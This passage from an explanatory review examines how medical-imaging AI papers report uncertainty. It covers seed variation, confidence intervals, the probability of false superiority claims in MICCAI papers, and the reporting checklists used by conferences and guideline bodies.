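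The reliability coefficient also does not account for variation from retraining. Training the same network from three seeds gave overlaps between map and ventricle of 0.465, 0.520 and 0.505, a standard deviation of 5.7% of the mean. Han and Kim recommend a different score, which measures how well the overlap identifies the videos where the network depends on the ventricle, partly because it varied by only 0.7%. But that score was about 0.51 for all three networks, where 0.5 is chance, and a score that carries almost no information will stay near 0.5. Relative to their distance above chance, the score varied by about 30% and the overlap by about 8%, so the claim that the score is more stable does not hold for this network.

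The other architecture, which Han and Kim trained only once, had an overlap of 4.20 times chance, compared with an average of 3.55 for the three seeds. If its overlap varies between seeds by the same percentage, the gap is about 2.4 standard errors, well below the 4.30 needed for significance at the 5% level when the variation is estimated from three runs.

### When people judge the maps

Studies with human judges also need enough judges. If 75% of people prefer one attribution map to another, a study needs about 29 judges, each making one choice, to detect that preference with 80% power. If 60% prefer it, the study needs about 194.

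Researchers usually ask each person for many judgements, which are not independent because people have consistent tastes. The formula for video frames applies here too. If ten people each judge 20 pairs of maps, and the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.2, their 200 judgements are about as informative as 42 independent ones. With the same correlation, 200 judgements from forty people who each judge five pairs are about as informative as 111 independent ones. If everyone sees the same few images, the result may not extend to other images, however many people take part.

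What researchers ask the judges matters as much as how many judges they use. Fresz and colleagues warn that users tend to overestimate how well they understand a model. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly, despite its known weaknesses, and another in which maps helped clinicians no more than the model's prediction alone. High ratings from a large panel show that people like the maps. To find out whether the maps help, researchers need to measure the judges' decisions with and without them, and calculate the sample size from the variation in those decisions.

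## What papers report and what venues require

For *Confidence intervals uncovered*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues read all 221 segmentation papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image computing. Although 83.3% of the papers claimed to outperform the state of the art, 54.8% gave no measure of variability, and only one gave confidence intervals.

A follow-up study estimated that 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers had more than a 5% chance of wrongly claiming that their method outperformed others. The 86% figure depends on a doubtful assumption about how often two classifiers fail on the same image. But under any plausible assumption, a lead of one percentage point on a test set of the usual size is weak evidence that a classifier is better.

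### The survey of segmentation papers

A segmentation network outlines a structure, such as a tumour, by labelling each pixel as inside or outside it. Researchers usually score the outline with the Dice similarity coefficient (DSC), which is twice the area shared by the network's outline and an expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. If each outline covers 100 pixels and they share 80, the DSC is 160/200, or 0.80.

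About 100 of the 221 papers gave some measure of variability, and 47% of those gave a standard deviation. But 61.7% of the papers with a standard deviation did not explain how it was calculated, so readers could not tell whether it described variation between patients, training runs or data splits. According to the follow-up study, only five segmentation papers gave the standard deviation on an independent test set, which readers need to calculate a confidence interval.

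Christodoulou and colleagues therefore estimated the missing standard deviations from the mean DSC. They fitted a curve to results from an earlier competition with 19 methods and ten tasks:

ln(SD) = 2.0310 + 0.0726 × DSC − 0.0008 × DSC²

Here DSC is a percentage. A mean of 80 gives a standard deviation of about 15 points. On 62 images, the median test set size for segmentation, the 95% confidence interval would extend almost 4 points on either side of the mean.

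The researchers checked the curve against 56 other competitions and reported a median error of 0.0024 in the width of the interval. Their quartiles for this error, 0.0097 and 0.0422, cannot both be right, because the median must lie between them. The first may be missing a minus sign. If the second is correct, a quarter of the errors were larger than 0.04, so the estimates are less reliable for individual papers than the median suggests.

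The survey had enough information to estimate intervals for 77 papers. The median interval was 0.03 wide, while the best method's median lead over the second best was 0.01. In 64.9% of the papers, the second-best method's average fell inside the best method's interval.

That overlap does not show that the two methods are equally good, because it does not account for their scores being paired by image. Christodoulou and colleagues acknowledge that they asked whether readers can trust a reported average, not whether one method beats another.

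### Estimating the probability of a false claim

The follow-up, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025), addressed the second question by estimating the probability that a paper's second-ranked method is really at least as good as its first-ranked one. This probability cannot exceed 50%, because the first-ranked method scored higher. The study added classification papers from the same conference. Enough information for the calculation appeared in 43 of the 126 classification papers and 131 of the 221 segmentation papers.

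For classification, suppose that method A alone is right on x_A test images and method B alone on x_B. The researchers treat all possible true rates as equally plausible before seeing the results. Their calculation, which they do by simulation, is then equivalent to

P(false claim) = P(q ≤ ½), where q follows a Beta(x_A + 1, x_B + 1) distribution

and q is the true share of A's wins among images that only one method gets right.

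Papers report the two accuracies but not how often each method alone is right (x_A and x_B), so the researchers had to assume the share of images that both methods get right, which they call the congruence. They measured it for five network architectures on 12 medical tasks and used the median, 67%. At this congruence, if A has an accuracy of 80% and B 79% on 500 images, A alone is right on 13% (65 images) and B alone on 12% (60 images). The probability of a false claim is then about 33%.

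For segmentation, the probability is the tail of a t distribution beyond

t = √n × lead/√(s_A² + s_B² − 2r × s_A × s_B)

where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two methods' scores and r is the correlation between them. The researchers assumed a correlation of 0.67, the median in the earlier competition. With 62 images, a lead of 0.01 and standard deviations of 0.15, t is 0.65 and the probability is about 26%.

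| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Median test set | 500 images | 62 images |
| Median lead over the second-ranked method | 0.01 (accuracy) | 0.01 (DSC) |
| Papers with a significance test | 13% | 10% |
| Papers with a false-claim probability above 5% | 86% | 53% |
| Papers with a false-claim probability above 30% | 58% | 25% |
| Test set needed to support a lead of 0.01 | At least 8 times the median | 10 times the median |

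In 58% of the classification papers, the probability that the claim is false is between 30% and 50%. In 28% it is between 5% and 30%, and in the other 14% it is below 5%. Averaged over these groups, the model's probabilities imply that between 19% and 38% of the classification claims are false, not 86%. For segmentation, the range is 9% to 23%.

### How far the assumptions can be trusted

The assumed congruence of 67% is too low for accurate classifiers. If two methods have accuracies of 90% and 89%, both must be right on at least 79% of the images. Where 67% was impossible, Christodoulou and colleagues used the nearest possible value, which is 79% in this example. At that value, the two methods never misclassify the same image, but in practice different networks tend to fail on the same difficult images.

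The table shows how this affects the result for accuracies of 90% and 89% on 500 images.

| Images that both methods get wrong | Probability of a false claim |
|---|---|
| 0% (the study's assumption) | 31% |
| 7% | 20% |
| 9% | 11% |

The study therefore probably overstates the risk for accurate classifiers, though the risk in this example stays above 5%. The researchers repeated their analysis with congruences of 47% and 83% and reached the same conclusion. This check cannot detect the problem when the two accuracies average more than 91.5%, because all three congruences, including the original, are then impossible and are replaced in the same way.

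Other simplifications make the study too lenient. It counts some validation sets as test sets, although researchers may have used them to choose a model. It doesn't adjust the first-ranked method's lead for the possibility that the method came first partly by luck. It also leaves out variation between training runs.

A lead can also be real but too small to help patients, since a large enough test set makes almost any difference statistically significant. In their earlier survey, Christodoulou and colleagues suggest borrowing superiority margins from clinical trials. Researchers would set the smallest useful lead in advance and claim superiority only if the whole confidence interval lay above it.

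### Adding variation between seeds

Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, extended the model to include underspecification, measured as the variation between seeds. For segmentation, they calculate the standard error of the lead as

√(SE² + δ_A² + δ_B²)

where SE is the error from the finite test set, and δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations of each method's score between seeds.

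They set both deviations to 1 point. With unlimited test images, SE falls to zero, but the standard error of the lead is still √2, or about 1.4 points. A measured lead of 1 point then has a 24% probability of being a false claim. In their simulations, researchers needed a lead of more than 3 points to be confident of a real improvement.

The calculation assumes one training run per method, but averaging over several runs reduces the seed variation. With unlimited images and a lead of 1 point, the probability of a false claim falls to 11% with three runs per method and to 4% with six. The extra term applies only to claims about methods, not to a choice between two trained networks.

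The 1-point value is uncertain. Sanchez and colleagues took it from studies with 32 to 537 training cases and 16 to 188 test cases. They warn that variation may be smaller on larger datasets, so they may have overestimated the risk for large test sets. Part of the spread measured on 16 or 91 cases is probably also sampling noise, which SE already includes. The classification studies measured the area under the ROC curve, which scores how well a model ranks diseased cases above healthy ones. Its spread may differ from that of accuracy.

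The spread can be far smaller. It was well below 1 point between Jordan's ImageNet classifiers, even on drawings, so it would not cast doubt on a 1-point lead. Researchers should therefore measure the spread for their own task or take it from a study of similar size.

### The rules in 2026

The main machine learning and vision conferences ask for some of this information, but their rules differ widely. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has a 16-question checklist that authors include in the paper but that doesn't count toward the page limit. CVPR, the largest computer vision conference, introduced a form for reporting compute in 2026.

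Researchers can also follow guidelines from outside conferences. REFORMS (2024) is a 32-item checklist, agreed on by 19 researchers, for scientific studies that use machine learning. CLAIM (2020, updated in 2024) covers medical imaging, and TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers models that predict a patient's diagnosis or future health. All three are voluntary unless a journal requires them. Authors use them to report what they did, so "we did not do this" can be an acceptable answer.

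| Rules | Seeds and error bars | Test-set size | Hardware and code | OOD tests and attribution maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | Error bars and the source of variation they cover | No separate question | Processor type, memory and running time; code encouraged | Nothing specific |
| CVPR 2026 | No rule | No rule | Mandatory hardware form; code encouraged | Nothing specific |
| REFORMS | Uncertainty of the results; no separate item on seeds | Number of samples | Computing environment and code | Evidence that findings generalise; nothing specific on maps |
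| CLAIM | Statistical uncertainty and how the weights were initialised | Reason for the sample size | Software and versions | Tests on external data; how authors validated their saliency maps |
| TRIPOD+AI | Confidence intervals, including for important subgroups | Justification of the sample size | Availability of code; no separate item on hardware | Differences between development and test data; nothing specific on maps |

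NeurIPS authors may answer "no" to a checklist question if they justify it. The instructions give the example of leaving out error bars because they would take too much computing time. Reviewers see the answers and can take them into account, and the checklist appears in the published paper.

CVPR's form is mandatory too, but authors have to complete only the hardware section and a final confirmation, which takes about five minutes. Authors who cannot or prefer not to share their data can submit an explanation instead. The optional sections cover the computing time for the main result and for the whole project, including failed attempts. The project total would help readers judge how much searching went into a result.

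CVPR does not show the form to readers or reviewers. It publishes only aggregated results and deletes the link between form and paper six months after the conference. The form asks for the main hardware configuration and leaves any others to a comments box. The organisers can therefore use it to study who has access to computing power, but it doesn't let readers check whether two methods ran on the same kind of machine.

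CVPR reviewers can still reward good practice, since their training tells them to consider reproducibility positively. It is harder for them to obtain missing results, because the CVPR author guidelines ask reviewers not to request significant new experiments for the rebuttal and to disregard any that authors add. Authors therefore need to include results from extra seeds in the original submission.

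CLAIM comes closest to what an attribution study needs because it has an item on how authors validated their maps. But authors could answer it with a few convincing examples, and no item specifically requires results from a randomised network or from several trained networks. None of the five covers which images authors used to choose a model for an OOD test, or whether an attack can find a known weakness. The 2019 recommendations on adversarial evaluation cover attacks in much more detail.

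### Whether checklists change practice

Authors often seem to ignore checklist items or treat them as irrelevant. MICCAI's reproducibility checklist already asked for an average and a measure of variation, such as error bars, but Christodoulou and colleagues found that most segmentation papers left out the measure of variation. Their survey does not show that the checklist had no effect, because nobody had done a similar count before it was introduced.

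The organisers of the NeurIPS 2019 reproducibility programme also found that in 87% of papers, authors saw value in clearly defining their metrics and statistics, but in 36% they judged that error bars did not apply to their results. Some of those papers may have been purely theoretical, though 36% is surprisingly high. The organisers reported that code accompanied almost 75% of accepted papers, up from less than 50% a year earlier. The conference had also introduced a policy encouraging authors to share code that year, so the checklist may not have caused the increase.

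Trosten examined ten highly cited CVPR papers from 2016 to 2020. Seven had public code, but none reported uncertainty or a significance test. The 11 papers on certified robustness had no confidence intervals either. Trosten points out that conferences encourage authors to publish code but do not encourage statistical tests in the same way. Ten papers judged by one person cannot establish that this caused the difference.

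### A paper that reports what is missing

Good reporting does not require perfect records. The ReuScope audit of capsule endoscopy images, by Choi and colleagues, includes an appendix that lists the hardware details they failed to record:

- For the main experiments, they recorded one Nvidia A100 GPU per training run.
- For some additional experiments, they recorded the GPU model but not the number of GPUs.
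- For a separate set of 28 runs on the Kvasir-Capsule dataset, they recorded neither.
- They did not record the exact revision of the pretrained network's code or a checksum of its weights.

This lets readers judge each result separately. The missing GPU records do not affect the main comparison, but without them nobody can rule out a hardware difference among the 28 Kvasir-Capsule runs. Choi and colleagues also disclose that in some of those runs the program reset its random number generators to zero before training. Two runs with different labels could therefore have started from the same seed, so they do not use the spread between runs to measure seed variation.

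They also released the predicted probabilities for every image from 170 trained networks. The files total 127 MB, and anyone can use them to recompute the main scores in about a minute on an ordinary processor. Readers can also check an average or compute a different interval without training any networks.

### Objections to stricter rules

Trosten accepts that most researchers lack the time and resources for repeated training, and argues that institutions, companies, publishers and reviewers must share the responsibility. But some of the missing information takes little extra work to report. Researchers can calculate a confidence interval for the test images, and count the images that only one method got right, without any extra training.

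Repeated training can also be practical when researchers start from a pretrained network. The 110 runs in ReuScope's main experiments, with ten seeds per condition, took 22 hours of computing in total. That does not help a group that needs months to train one large model. Such a group can still report a single run, as long as it limits its claim to that model and does not attribute a small lead to the training method.

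Larger medical test sets are harder to build because experts have to label the images and some diseases are rare. Requiring 4,000 images for every classification study would rule out much useful work. Requiring an interval instead would allow that work and show readers how little a small study can establish.

There is a real risk that authors will just tick the boxes on a checklist, as shown by the segmentation papers that printed a standard deviation without explaining it. Questions that authors can answer with "yes" make this more likely. It would be better to ask for the number of seeds, the number of patients and the source of variation behind each error bar. Readers can check those answers against the results if the venue publishes them with the paper, as NeurIPS does.

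Trosten argues that single runs do not compare methods on equal terms, even when every paper reports them, because researchers differ in how much they select their best runs, datasets and baselines. If everyone selected equally, readers still would not know whether a small lead was more than chance.

A fixed minimum of ten seeds would favour laboratories with more GPUs over smaller groups, and those laboratories may already have an advantage. According to *61. CVPR 2026 Recap*, a blog post by an attendee, the compute survey showed a strong correlation between GPU count and acceptance. The post suggests that groups with more GPUs can run more experiments, which makes them more likely to find something that works. It does not give the size of the correlation, and well-equipped laboratories may also have more staff and experience.

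If the explanation is right, it is a reason to require papers to report the number of attempts rather than to require a minimum number of runs. Readers could then allow for lucky results, and a small group with few attempts would have very little extra work.
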